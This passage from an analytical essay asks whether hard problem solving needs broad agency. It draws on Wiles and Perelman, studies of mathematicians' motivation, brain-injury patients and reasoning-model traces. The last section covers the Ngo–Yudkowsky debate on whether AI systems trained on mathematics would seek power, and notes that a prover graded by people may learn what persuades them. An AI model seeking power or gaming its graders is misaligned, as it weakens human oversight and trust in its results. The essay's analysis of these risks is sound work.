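- He used a lecture course for checking. In 1993 he confided in his Princeton colleague Nick Katz, and the two disguised their weekly checking sessions as a graduate course. The source for this is a video transcript on Coconote, which is weaker than Wiles's own interviews.
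- He kept the announcement quiet until the last moment. The Abel Prize biography notes that he gave his lectures in Cambridge, England, a title that revealed nothing.
- He protected his time when Katz's questions exposed a gap in the proof. Awesome Stories quotes a BBC account in which colleagues pressed him to release the manuscript and he went back to working in his attic. He also invited Richard Taylor to help, as he told NOVA, and they repaired the proof after about a year.

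Most of these acts required Wiles to predict how other people would behave. Publishing saved-up papers hid his project only because colleagues would assume he was working on whatever he published, and the course hid the checking because nobody would wonder why two professors met every week. Many of his subgoals concerned people's attention and beliefs, so Yudkowsky's remark that people want to prove subtheorems on the way to theorems understates the range of things Wiles wanted.

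On the other hand, Wiles needed these subgoals because he had curious colleagues, a limited ability to concentrate and a department that expected publications. A solver whom nobody could interrupt would have had no reason to work in secret. Wiles also didn't subordinate everything to the proof. He told NOVA that he could relax only with his children, who wanted a story and weren't interested in Fermat. After the announcement, according to Nautilus, he turned down an offer to model jeans for Gap. Singh's *Who is Andrew Wiles* describes him as a modest man who obviously hated publicity and at first didn't want to be filmed.

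### Perelman and what single cases can show

In 2002 and 2003 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted three papers online that led to a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a question from 1904 about how to recognize a three-dimensional sphere. He had worked on the problem largely alone for years, and he never submitted the papers to a journal. He declined the Fields Medal in 2006 and a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2010.

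The Clay Institute announced its million-dollar prize in 2000, before Perelman finished his proof. His refusal of the prize suggests that money wasn't what kept him working, although people can change their minds about a reward once they have earned it. But he objected that Richard Hamilton, whose method he had built on, deserved as much credit as he did, and turning down the prize over this shows that he cared strongly about how other people were treated.

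Perelman is a counterexample to the claim that mathematicians solve famous problems only for prizes, and Wiles is a counterexample to the claim that pure mathematicians never scheme. But neither case can show that hard mathematics requires lasting desire, since we know about both men only because they succeeded. Many people may have wanted a proof of Fermat's last theorem as badly as Wiles did and died without one. Those who never cared about a problem would have given it up early, so we can't observe how well they would have done if made to continue. To show that lasting desire isn't necessary, we would have to find someone who solved a problem after working on it for years without caring about it.

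### Why mathematicians choose and keep problems

Interviews give a less dramatic picture of motivation. For *Research mathematicians' practices in selecting mathematical problems*, Misfeldt and Johansen (2015) interviewed 13 men with tenured posts in pure mathematics, mostly for 30 to 60 minutes each. They asked the first four how they start work on a problem, and all four began talking about how they choose one instead. One mathematician later said that the greatest art is finding the problems "we can solve".

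When choosing a problem, these mathematicians considered whether it interested them, whether it continued their earlier work, how likely they were to get stuck and how colleagues would respond. Misfeldt and Johansen classed funding, university politics and usefulness as unimportant to the choice. According to an abstract from the same project, *Values of problem choice and communication*, mathematicians also give much thought to how a few leading figures in their own community would judge a problem. Choosing a problem is therefore consequentialist cognition about a career, and colleagues' reactions are among the outcomes that mathematicians predict.

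Several mathematicians spoke of "having" a problem for years. They couldn't force the right idea to come, so they worked on several problems at once and let some rest. Problems also lasted for years because they changed. One mathematician found new questions as he developed new methods, and he often considered the methods more important than the solution. Wiles similarly told NOVA that a problem is good because of the mathematics it generates.

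Soares's picture of someone who keeps returning to one target fits Wiles better than it fits this other mathematician, who can change targets when the work leads somewhere more interesting. *How do I choose research problems to work on?* (2024) repeats the control theorist Bassam Bamieh's distinction between people who pursue one important problem with whatever methods they can find and people who take their favourite tools from problem to problem. Researchers of both kinds may work for decades, but only the first kind need to want one particular result for long.

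Mathematicians also work on problems for pleasure. Misfeldt and Johansen summarize Leone Burton's interviews with 70 research mathematicians, who described excitement at exploring new territory and something close to euphoria on solving a problem. Wiles told the magazine Plus that moments of illumination are "what we live for". These accounts support Ngo's view that emotions and rewards motivate human thinkers, but they don't show that a thinker without them could do the same work.

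All of this evidence is self-reported by people who stayed in the profession and may remember their choices as wiser than they were. The 13 men had reached secure posts, which make it easier to keep working on one problem for years.

### Motivation and growth in school mathematics

Mathematicians must first acquire their skill, and there is much more data on how motivation affects learning. Murayama, Pekrun and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Long-Term Growth in Students' Mathematics Achievement*, followed 3,530 students in Bavaria from Grade 5, when they were about 12, to Grade 10. The students took a mathematics test every year, and the tests were linked so that all scores were on the same scale. In Grades 5 and 7, they also took an intelligence test and filled in questionnaires.

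The questionnaires covered three kinds of motivation. Perceived control is the belief that effort improves performance ("the harder I try, the better I perform"). Intrinsic motivation is working because the subject is interesting, and extrinsic motivation here is working for good grades. Students also reported whether they tried to connect ideas (deep strategies) or memorize steps (surface strategies).

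The researchers described each student's scores by the curve

score = g₀ + g₁(1 − e^(−0.06x)),

where x is the number of years since the start, g₀ is the starting level and g₁ is the total growth the student would eventually reach if the curve continued. The table gives the difference in points that goes with scoring one standard deviation higher on each measure, holding the other measures, gender, family background and type of school constant. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

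| Measure | Level in Grade 5 | Total growth from Grade 5 | Level in Grade 7 | Total growth from Grade 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | 2.21* | 3.78* | 3.35* | −2.76 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 1.53* | 1.04 | 0.37 | 4.51* |
| Extrinsic motivation | 0.74* | 1.56 | 1.18* | −0.55 |
| Deep strategies | −0.41 | −2.52 | −0.49 | 4.64* |
| Surface strategies | −1.60* | −5.99* | −1.49* | −0.81 |
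| Intelligence | 4.72* | 0.24 | 6.10* | 0.37 |

Murayama and colleagues found that intelligence was by far the best predictor of how good students already were at mathematics, but it didn't predict how much they improved. Perceived control in Grade 5 and intrinsic motivation in Grade 7 did predict improvement. The researchers conclude that what matters most for growth is "not how smart you are, but how motivated you are and how you study".

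That conclusion is too strong. The growth figures refer to a limit that students would approach only long after leaving school. Between Grades 7 and 10, a student completes about 16% of the total growth (1 − e^(−0.18)). One more standard deviation of intrinsic motivation in Grade 7 is therefore associated with roughly 0.7 extra points by Grade 10, while the average student gains about 22. Students one standard deviation higher in intelligence already lead by 6 points in Grade 7, and they keep that lead.

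The pattern also looks fragile. Intrinsic motivation predicted growth from Grade 7 but not from Grade 5, while perceived control predicted growth from Grade 5 but not from Grade 7. Murayama and colleagues suggest that children understand their own reasons for studying only as they get older, which is plausible, but they proposed this after seeing the results. Intelligence may also affect growth through the type of school, which the researchers held constant. Bavaria assigns children to schools largely on earlier achievement, and students in the more academic schools improved more. The researchers also stress that these are correlations, and students who improve may enjoy mathematics more as a result.

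### Learning, finishing and single steps

The claim that people need motivation to learn mathematics is easy to confuse with the claims that they need it to finish long work or to take each step of a proof.

Motivation probably helps people learn mathematics, but the Bavarian results don't show that they need much of it. Students who reported little interest still learned a great deal, presumably because they had to attend school. Motivation may matter more for researchers, who keep studying for a decade after school stops being compulsory.

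There is better evidence that people need some lasting motivation to finish long work on their own. Wiles had to return to the problem after every failure, and the mathematicians in the interviews stayed with problems for years because ideas didn't come on demand. These mathematicians had different motives, including a childhood wish, interest in a method and the respect of colleagues. Only Wiles clearly wanted to prove one particular theorem throughout. Christiano's objection also applies to groups, where a few people can supply the lasting aim for the rest.

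There is little reason to think that each step in solving a problem needs its own desire. In May 1993 Wiles was casually reading a paper when a sentence about a 19th-century construction caught his attention, and he realized that it might complete his proof. His long-standing desire to prove the theorem explains why he was at his desk and probably why he noticed the sentence, but whether the construction worked depended only on the mathematics. The General Problem Solver chose its steps without wanting anything in the ordinary sense, and people paid a small fee to take part in experiments choose theirs in much the same way. Motivation does affect which steps people attempt, because someone who can't bear frustration will abandon a good approach too early.

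### Whether a mathematical wish is broad agency

Of the four senses of consequentialist cognition that apply to a mathematician, a lasting wish to solve a problem belongs to wanting and persisting. Broad agency requires more than a wish confined to mathematics. Wiles chose his problem himself and pursued it for a long time, but the outcome he wanted was a fact about whole numbers.

Wiles's secrecy makes the boundary less clear. He wanted only a theorem, yet he managed his colleagues' beliefs to get it, using an ordinary human ability to understand and mislead people that he already had. In someone with that ability, a narrow goal can lead to acts in many domains whenever there are obstacles to reaching it. Wiles's case supports this part of Soares's argument best. The case doesn't show that the ability came from the mathematics, or that the proof would have been impossible without it.

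People can also leave many of their practical affairs to others and still do mathematics for a lifetime. Paul Erdős, who wrote about 1,500 papers, travelled from one colleague's home to the next and let his friend Ronald Graham handle much of his money and paperwork. But Erdős chose to live that way, and he arranged the visits and collaborations himself. Patients who lose their initiative through brain injury provide a better test of how much everyday agency mathematics needs, because they didn't choose to lose it.

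## Problem solving after brain injury that impairs everyday agency

Healthy people develop problem solving and broad agency together, so studying them can't show whether one requires the other. Brain injury sometimes leaves a person much less able to run their own life but hardly changes their test scores. If these patients can still search for solutions to problems, then that search doesn't depend on the abilities they lost. The third step of Yudkowsky's appeal would then be usually true of people but not a requirement for solving problems.

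### The logic of a dissociation

The standard evidence that two abilities are separable is a dissociation, in which a patient loses one ability and keeps the other. But the spared task may just be easier. A sprained ankle can stop someone from running but not from walking, even though both use the same legs. Similarly, running a household for a year is harder than a half-hour test, so a mild decline in every ability could leave a patient unable to run a household without lowering their test score.

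Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which one patient passes reasoning tests but can't manage daily life and another manages daily life but fails the tests. A difference in difficulty between the tests and daily life can't explain both patients. But researchers seldom have scores from before the injury, so someone whose IQ fell from 130 to 110 looks unharmed because 110 is still above average. Doctors also tend to write up their most striking patients, so published cases show what can happen but not how often.

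A single clear case of a patient who lost broad agency and kept strong problem solving would refute the claim that strong problem solving needs agency, but not the weaker claim that the two usually occur together.

### Patient EVR

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant they called EVR. He was prudent and responsible until the age of 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour, as Schneider and Koenigs (2017) recount in a review. The operation damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, on both sides. Before it he was happily married with two children and was a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*

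Afterwards he went through two divorces in two years and drifted from job to job. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he also went bankrupt after entering a risky business with a man of doubtful reputation. The changes in his behaviour lasted throughout the eight years that Eslinger and Damasio covered. Yet his intelligence and memory were above average, and he did so well on many neuropsychological tests that people thought he was malingering. His earlier career is only a rough guide to his ability before the tumour, but nothing in his scores suggested that it had declined.

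In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR could still reason about the kind of situation he handled badly. The tasks were to think of several ways to deal with a social problem, predict what an action might lead to, and fill in the steps that would take a character from the start of a story to a given ending. He did as well as healthy people or better. The story task is close to means–ends analysis, with other people as its subject.

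He could list options and predict their results, but he had trouble ranking them. *Economic and social values in the brain* quotes the original report's account of how he might take hours to choose a restaurant, discussing each one's seating plan and menu details. These considerations were all relevant, but they didn't lead him to a decision.

EVR is an awkward case for testing step 3 because he still pursued outcomes in the world. He took jobs, remarried and started a business on his own initiative. His case shows that someone can reason well on tests and run his life badly, but it doesn't show that search survives in someone who has lost initiative.

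### Why ventromedial patients choose badly

Other patients with ventromedial damage resemble EVR. *Emotion-based learning* says they often have normal intelligence and near-normal scores on tests of "executive" functions such as planning and switching between rules, but repeatedly enter unsuitable relationships and business deals. In 1994 Antoine Bechara and colleagues, including Damasio, designed a card game to reproduce this poor decision-making in the laboratory. Players draw from four decks. Two pay $100 a card but carry fines of $1,250 in every ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card and carry fines of $250 in every ten, for a net gain of $250.

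Healthy players learn to prefer the modest decks, but the patients kept drawing from the losing ones. The researchers considered whether the patients were too sensitive to reward, insensitive to punishment, or insensitive to any future consequence. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* explains that they then reversed the order, so that the punishment came immediately and the reward later. The patients still chose badly, which suggested that future consequences, good or bad, had little effect on them. Cohen (1999) notes that such people are "rationally aware" of the likely harm.

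Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered a rival explanation in 2005. In the original game, the losing decks start with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn a good first impression. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove that run, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy players. These patients may therefore have trouble changing a preference once they have formed it.

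Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested directly whether patients rank their options consistently, by having participants choose repeatedly between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. Patients changed their minds more often than other people did, but their choices still fitted transitive preferences, in which someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. So the patients seem to have a ranking but apply it unreliably. Frontal damage can even improve some decisions. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied 17 people with damage to the middle of one frontal lobe and one with ventromedial damage on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was likelier to win and then bet on it. Healthy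 people's previous bets influenced their next ones, and the patients showed less of this bias.

Someone who can't reliably rank restaurants might still do well on a textbook problem, because the problem largely determines which options are better. In Pólya's water puzzle, 5 quarts is wrong whatever the solver feels about it. In research, however, mathematicians have to choose between directions before any of them has succeeded or failed. Gowers calls the ability to choose well a nose for progress, and Poincaré credited a sense of beauty. If those judgments depend on the same brain area as choosing a restaurant, a patient could pass every reasoning test and still be unable to do research. The tests these patients took can't settle this.

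### Patients who start almost nothing

People with auto-activation deficit come much closer to losing broad agency altogether. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who had recovered from toxic damage to the brain. Their intellect was normal and they had few or no problems with movement, but they did very little unless someone stimulated them. Scans showed damage to the basal ganglia, groups of cells deep in both sides of the brain, mainly in the globus pallidus. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later reported eight patients with inertia and loss of drive but preserved intellect.

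Laplane and Dubois named the syndrome in *Auto-Activation Deficit* (2001) and stressed that outside stimulation can completely reverse it. Left alone, these patients typically say that their minds are empty. Baars quotes several of their cases in *Empty mind* (2002). One man spent 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to start mowing, until his son told him to move. Another had been an active businessman before a wasp sting led to brain damage. He did almost nothing all day but could play high-level bridge when prompted.

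The bridge player may be the best single case against the strong reading of step 3. A good player works out from the bidding and early tricks which cards the others hold, plans how to win enough tricks, and chooses each card for its consequences. This is consequentialist cognition, and it includes predicting what other people will do. But the evidence is a clinical remark. Laplane and Dubois don't give a score, and bridge players can do a lot from habit.

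Damage to the basal ganglia doesn't usually cause this kind of apathy. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (1994) reviewed 240 published cases and found abulia, a loss of initiative and spontaneous thought, in 13% of them. Among patients with damage to the caudate nucleus, a part of the basal ganglia, 28% had abulia. Patients who have this apathy but a well-preserved intellect are rarer still. A later sleep study recruited only 13 people with auto-activation deficit, and Medical Xpress (2013) reported that they "could often do math" when prompted.

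### Test results from single patients

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes in both caudate nuclei, he lost nearly all initiative. For more than seven years he never started a conversation with his neurologist, but sat in silence until the first question and then answered it appropriately. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said "nothing."

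The professor's intellectual functioning remained high and his memory was intact. The exception was the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which the examiner has a secret rule for sorting cards, such as by colour, and tells the person only whether each card is right or wrong. He hadn't found the first rule after 50 tries. The test requires a small search, in which the person guesses a rule, tries it and drops it when it fails, so his failure matters more than a poor vocabulary result would. Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer, was moderately impaired on the card sorting test.

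*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes the three years after a heroin overdose stopped the circulation of LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide with eight years of schooling. Four months after the overdose, he had so little initiative that he could complete only some of the tests. The table gives some of his later scores, with the usual range for healthy people.

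| Test | Task | Usual score | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | Choose the piece that completes a pattern | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence | Answer questions about words, facts and reasoning | 100 ± 15 | 79 | 84 |
| Backward digit span | Repeat a list of digits in reverse | 5 ± 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Modified Wisconsin test | Find the rules for sorting cards | 5 ± 1 | 2 | 3 |
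| Letter fluency | List words that begin with a given letter | 16 ± 5 | 3 | 9 |

Between the last two sets of tests, LD's scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He began to choose films and go shopping on his own. His score on Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, was average while he still lacked drive and didn't rise when his drive came back. His scores on finding rules and holding digits in mind were poor throughout. If low drive had caused those poor scores, they should have improved much more as his drive returned.

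Habib also discusses a travelling salesman who showed the reverse pattern after two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. His memory and abstract reasoning were poor at first and recovered over a year, but his inertia remained. The two men's recoveries form a double dissociation. Riveros and colleagues cite a few other patients whose brain damage impaired either drive or executive functions but not both. They also acknowledge that LD's injury was diffuse, which makes it hard to link each loss to a particular brain region.

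### What the inert patients have lost

After a brain injury, people may want something but not act on it. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* notes that people with this inertia often talk about their plans and goals but lack the drive to begin. In the experiment in *Disconnecting force from money*, patients with auto-activation deficit squeezed a hand grip. In one task the experimenter told them how hard to squeeze, and in another a harder squeeze won more money. The patients could adjust their grip to the instructions, but the amount of money on offer had little effect on how hard they squeezed.

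*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man whose intelligence was in the normal range. After strokes in both globi pallidi, he lost his job and didn't apply for unemployment benefit. He had been a music enthusiast, but when he moved house he didn't set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered".

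KD did a task in which a light turned from red to amber to green and he had to look at a target as soon as the light was green. Quicker responses earned more money, so planning the eye movement before the light changed was a worthwhile gamble, despite the risk of a small fine. Healthy people responded early on 42% of trials and KD on 8%. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, his early responses rose from 14% at the start of the session to 43% at the end. Longer treatment with a related drug made him more motivated and sociable.

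KD's recovery fits Ngo's view of human drives, because the drugs acted on his response to reward and his intelligence was already normal without them. But planning an eye movement half a second ahead is very different from planning a proof, and the evidence comes from one man.

### Frontal patients and matchsticks

Damage to the sides of the frontal lobes seems to have improved problem solving in one study. In *Better without (lateral) frontal cortex?* (Reverberi, Toraldo and colleagues, 2005), 35 patients with a single area of brain damage and 23 healthy people attempted matchstick arithmetic, which involves moving one stick to correct a false equation. On the hardest type of problem, 82% of the patients with damage to the sides of the frontal lobes succeeded, compared with 43% of the healthy people.

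Reverberi and colleagues had predicted this by combining two theories. Chris Frith proposed that the lateral frontal cortex narrows the responses a person considers to those that seem suitable. Knoblich and his colleagues argued that the hard matchstick problems are hard because people exclude the right move without noticing. People who have lost some of this narrowing should therefore consider the right move sooner.

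The groups were small. The 43% is 10 of 23 people, so a few different answers would have changed the result. Later evidence is mixed. In 2017 Caroline Di Bernardi Luft and colleagues passed a weak current through the scalps of healthy people to reduce activity in the left lateral frontal cortex, which made them more likely to solve the problems that need the biggest break with habit. But Bieth cites several studies in which patients with prefrontal damage did worse on creativity tasks, though his list wrongly includes the matchstick study, which found the opposite.

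The matchstick result doesn't show that people solve hard problems better with less control. A matchstick equation allows only a few dozen moves, and any of them can be checked at a glance, so considering more of them takes little effort. A proof allows far more possible steps, and a solver who narrowed them less would soon have too many to search. In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues reported on 80 patients with brain damage. Patients who had lost more of Duncan's multiple-demand network, which includes much of the lateral frontal cortex, had larger declines in reasoning about novel problems.

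Reverberi and colleagues also chose their patients by the location of their brain damage, not because they had stopped managing their lives. Their study therefore offers evidence about how goals can mislead someone who is stuck on a problem, but hardly any about whether people can still search for solutions after losing broad agency.

### Whether short tests are enough

In most of these studies, the examiner chose the problem, told the patient when to begin and stayed until it was finished. The examiner thus supplied some of the initiative the patient lacked, so these tests tend to make reasoning look more independent of initiative than it is.

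Patients often do worse when they have to organize the work themselves. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess sent three people with frontal injuries and good scores on standard tests to run simple errands in a shopping street. The patients organized the errands inefficiently and broke the rules they had been given. In a 2000 study closer to professional work, Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman gave an experienced architect with right prefrontal damage two hours to redesign their laboratory. He was still highly intelligent and understood the task, but he began proposing solutions late and, unlike a healthy architect of similar background, never developed a detailed plan. He seemed to have kept his knowledge but lost the control that Schoenfeld found in his mathematicians.

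The patients had also learned to reason before they were injured, and they may have needed drive to acquire skills that they could later use without it. Patients injured in infancy provide some evidence on this. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. Both had developed normal basic cognitive abilities despite the injury. Unlike EVR, they reasoned poorly about social and moral problems even when the problems were hypothetical. Neither was inert, however, so their cases don't show whether a child who never started anything on their own could learn mathematics.

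None of these studies shows a patient doing research mathematics after losing everyday agency. The professor comes closest, since colleagues respected him in his field. After his strokes he sometimes taught, but he said he did it only as a routine, and he went to board meetings but never offered to speak. Habib mentions no new research by him in those seven years.

An experiment could separate the examiner's contribution from the patient's. A mathematically trained patient with auto-activation deficit would work on an unfamiliar problem for several days. On some days an assistant would say "please go on" whenever the patient stopped, without giving hints, and on other days the assistant would stay silent. If the patient made progress only with the reminders, this would suggest that the search for a solution needs something to sustain it, but not necessarily the patient's own drive. If the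 patient made little progress even with the reminders, the lost drive may have done more than get the patient started, perhaps by helping the patient judge which ideas were worth pursuing.

### What remains of the third step

These cases count against a strong reading of step 3, that anyone who can search well must also pursue outcomes on their own initiative. LD reasoned through unfamiliar patterns at an average level while starting almost nothing on his own, and a businessman in a similar state planned hands of bridge. The evidence is limited to a few patients, some of whom were impaired on the tests that most resemble search. Still, it fits Ngo's view that people could lose their drives without losing their reasoning.

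Step 3 still holds as a description of healthy people, and perhaps as a claim about long work. No patient here finished a long project of their own after losing their drive, as Soares's argument would predict. Christiano's reply also applies, because relatives and examiners restored a good deal of activity just by asking for it. Nobody has tried to keep up that prompting for the length of a research project.

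These patients lost the initiative to act in the world but kept much of the ability. EVR could reason about other people's problems, the bridge player could anticipate his opponents, and the man with the lawn mower moved when someone told him to. They are therefore more like Ngo's planner, which waits for someone to give it a goal, than like the purely mathematical mind he also imagined.

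## Whether the human case carries over to AI systems

Most of the patients learned to reason before their injuries, with ordinary drives and an evolved brain, both of which AI systems lack. The last step of the appeal is to infer that what is true of human mathematicians is probably true of machines that become strong at mathematics. That inference depends on how closely neural network training resembles human evolution, and Ngo thought the resemblance was poor.

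### Evolution and training

In his summary of the first session, Ngo listed ways evolution had shaped people to seek power. Their ancestors had bodies that needed to survive in a harsh environment, their genes passed on very little knowledge, and their societies rewarded people who gained power. He argued that training a network on mathematical or scientific research optimizes it much less for seeking power than evolution optimized people.

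The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to record the trillions of connections in an adult brain. Ngo called this limit the genomic bottleneck. Because of it, each child has to relearn what its parents knew, so selection favoured brains that were good at learning new things. Ngo thought that people would have been much worse at novel tasks if their genes could have passed on more information, and he counted the bottleneck among the reasons humans are so agentic. An artificial neural network has no such bottleneck, because its makers can copy every connection.

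Yudkowsky accepted the bottleneck and the struggle to survive as facts about humans, but denied that people want to take over the world only because it resembles things they evolved to do. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who followed the discussion, suggested that differences between men and women might be relevant. Yudkowsky replied that men may seek power for unintelligent reasons, but that "smart men and women follow the same reasoning when they are smart enough." If so, a machine without ancestral drives could also conclude by reasoning that it should seek power. However, his evidence was a few people he knew, and the reasoning only applies to someone who has a use for power. A mind that wants only a proof has little use for power unless something prevents it from finding the proof.

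They also disagreed about abilities that training doesn't reward. Ngo expected an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days to lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a month, because it had never been trained to remember for that long. Yudkowsky pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained with a span of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked with about 4,000. The example shows that an ability can extend well beyond the range it was trained on. It is weaker evidence that a new kind of ability, such as pursuing outcomes in the world, would appear without being rewarded.

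Ngo proposed estimating when a system that designs tiny machines might start to model humans by comparing the extra reward from doing so with the extra reward from getting better at design. Yudkowsky objected that humans didn't get nuclear power by being rewarded for power plants. The comparison is still useful for mathematics. A prover gains no extra reward by modelling the people who run it if a computer checks its proofs, but if people grade the proofs, it may gain reward by learning what persuades them.

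Ngo drew some comfort from GPT-3's ability to do reasoning tasks without first training in complex environments. Yudkowsky suspected that a dangerous system would have a dial that made it more capable when turned up, such as the search depth of a game-playing program, and he noted that GPT-3 had no such dial. Later systems called reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer, fit parts of both views. Like GPT-3, they first learn to predict text. Their makers then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a reward, such as a correct answer. They also have a kind of dial, because their accuracy rises when they have longer to work, as Li and colleagues note of OpenAI's o1.

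### Schoenfeld's labels on a model's working

The working that reasoning models write out looks a lot like a think-aloud protocol, with remarks such as "But wait, hold on." In September 2025, Li and colleagues labelled such working with Schoenfeld's episodes, which he had devised for analysing videotapes of people solving problems. They collected answers to 1,385 SAT mathematics questions from DeepSeek-R1, a model whose working is public, and labelled 38 of the answers by hand, 3,087 sentences in total. A sentence that substitutes a number into an equation counts as implementing, and one that suggests trying some values to look for a pattern counts as exploring. Remarks like "hold on" count as monitoring, a label added later to the original six.

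Li and colleagues then counted how often one label followed another. After a planning sentence, R1's next sentence was implementing 40% of the time. After an implementing sentence, it was implementing again 63% of the time and checking 18% of the time. They conclude that the pattern aligns strongly with human behaviour, but they labelled no human solvers. SAT questions are also fairly routine, whereas Schoenfeld chose problems for which his solvers had no ready method. Sentences are also much smaller units than his episodes, and counting the transitions between them can't show whether a model ever gave up a failing approach, which his students had the most trouble doing.

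In December 2025 some of the same researchers extended the method in a system called ThinkARM, described in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025). They had 15 models solve 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems, which produced 410,991 sentences, and they added a label for stating the answer. They labelled 7,067 sentences by hand, compared several language models as labellers, and chose GPT-5, which agreed with the human labels on 86% of sentences. The table shows the share of text in each activity for some of the models.

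| Activity | Qwen-3-32B, with reasoning | Qwen-3-32B, without | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the problem | 2.9% | 6.9% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Analysing | 25.6% | 13.0% | 30.8% | 22.7% |
| Planning | 7.8% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| Implementing | 36.9% | 65.8% | 36.4% | 40.8% |
| Exploring | 11.6% | 1.0% | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| Verifying | 10.5% | 3.4% | 10.2% | 4.8% |
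| Monitoring | 1.8% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answering | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| Average length in tokens | 12,931 | 2,649 | 9,250 | 690 |

Qwen-3-32B gives the cleanest comparison because it appears both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it wrote almost five times as much and spent about 1,500 tokens exploring, compared with 26 without. Non-reasoning models mostly moved forward from analysis to implementation, while reasoning models repeatedly switched between exploring and monitoring or checking. These loops were among the patterns that best distinguished the two groups.

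The loops resemble the comments on progress that set Schoenfeld's mathematicians apart from his students. Li, Fan and colleagues also examined 500 reasoning traces from five models to find features associated with correct answers. Answers were more often right when the model moved from exploring to monitoring or back to analysis. They were more often wrong when exploration took up a large share of the text, or when the model went straight from exploring to checking or to a final answer. These are correlations, and harder problems probably cause both more exploration and more mistakes.

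A model can also learn the pattern from a stronger model without becoming as strong. One of the 15 models had only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its text was 13% exploration and 11% verification, close to R1's figures. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini are reasoning models that hide their working, and their visible answers contained less than 1% exploration. The labels therefore describe what a model writes, which may not reflect how well it searches.

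The test for goal-directed search, which is to change the goal, would be easier to run on a model than on a person. A researcher could stop R1 halfway through a problem, change what the problem asks for and let it continue from the same point hundreds of times. If it kept deriving quantities that only the old question needed, its working would look more like habit. Neither labelling study ran this test.

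### People and models on the same problems

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 problems that need no specialist knowledge and gave them to both people and models. Ten were word problems, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases. People recruited online thought aloud while solving some of the problems, which gave 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen models attempted all 30, which gave 450 more. GPT-4.1 marked where each transcript showed any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as working backward, checking a step or managing goals.

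The models showed nearly every element that people did, but monitored and controlled their reasoning differently. When people went wrong, their transcripts became incoherent and included more remarks about what they did and didn't know, while the models' wrong answers stayed highly coherent. Models also tended to start building a solution before working out what the problem involved. Successful attempts by both people and models began by identifying the problem's important features, as Schoenfeld's mathematician did.

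The researchers then gave models an outline of the order in which successful solvers had worked. The strongest models improved by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, while weaker ones got worse. The strong models could apparently work in a better order but didn't do so without help, which in Schoenfeld's terms means they had the strategies but lacked some of the control.

None of this compares AI models with mathematicians. The participants were ordinary adults, and only the word problems were much like mathematics. *How Far Are We?* (2026) comes nearer to expert work. It uses a mathematical modelling contest in which entrants turn a practical question into mathematics, solve it and check that the result makes sense. It reports that AI models understood the problems well but did much worse than human experts at solving the mathematical models, writing code and validating the results.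 Mistakes from early stages went uncorrected. Fluency with the mathematics did not give these AI models enough control to finish a practical job well, though newer ones may do better.

A model's imitation of human reasoning can also be too coherent. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared models' predictions of what students using a tutoring program would say next with what the students had said. It found the models "Overly Coherent, Verbose, and Confident", in the words of its subtitle. A transcript in which a model reasons like a struggling student may therefore be more orderly than a real student's reasoning. The study tested models imitating people, so it doesn't show how they solve problems of their own.

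### What the written working leaves out

Ericsson and Simon treated a person's speech as a by-product of thinking. A model's written reasoning does more, because the model uses everything it has written so far to produce the next word. In that respect the text is more like rough calculation, which the solver needs, than a commentary. But the network also does a great deal of computation between words, and none of it appears in the text.

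*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) calls it unclear how a model's written reasoning relates to the computations that produce its answer. The study compared choices instead of words, fitting one mathematical description of behaviour, with parameters for things such as memory and strategy, to both people and models. With longer reasoning, the models drew inferences in more human-like ways. This comparison does not rely on what the models wrote, but it reveals less about the steps leading to each choice.

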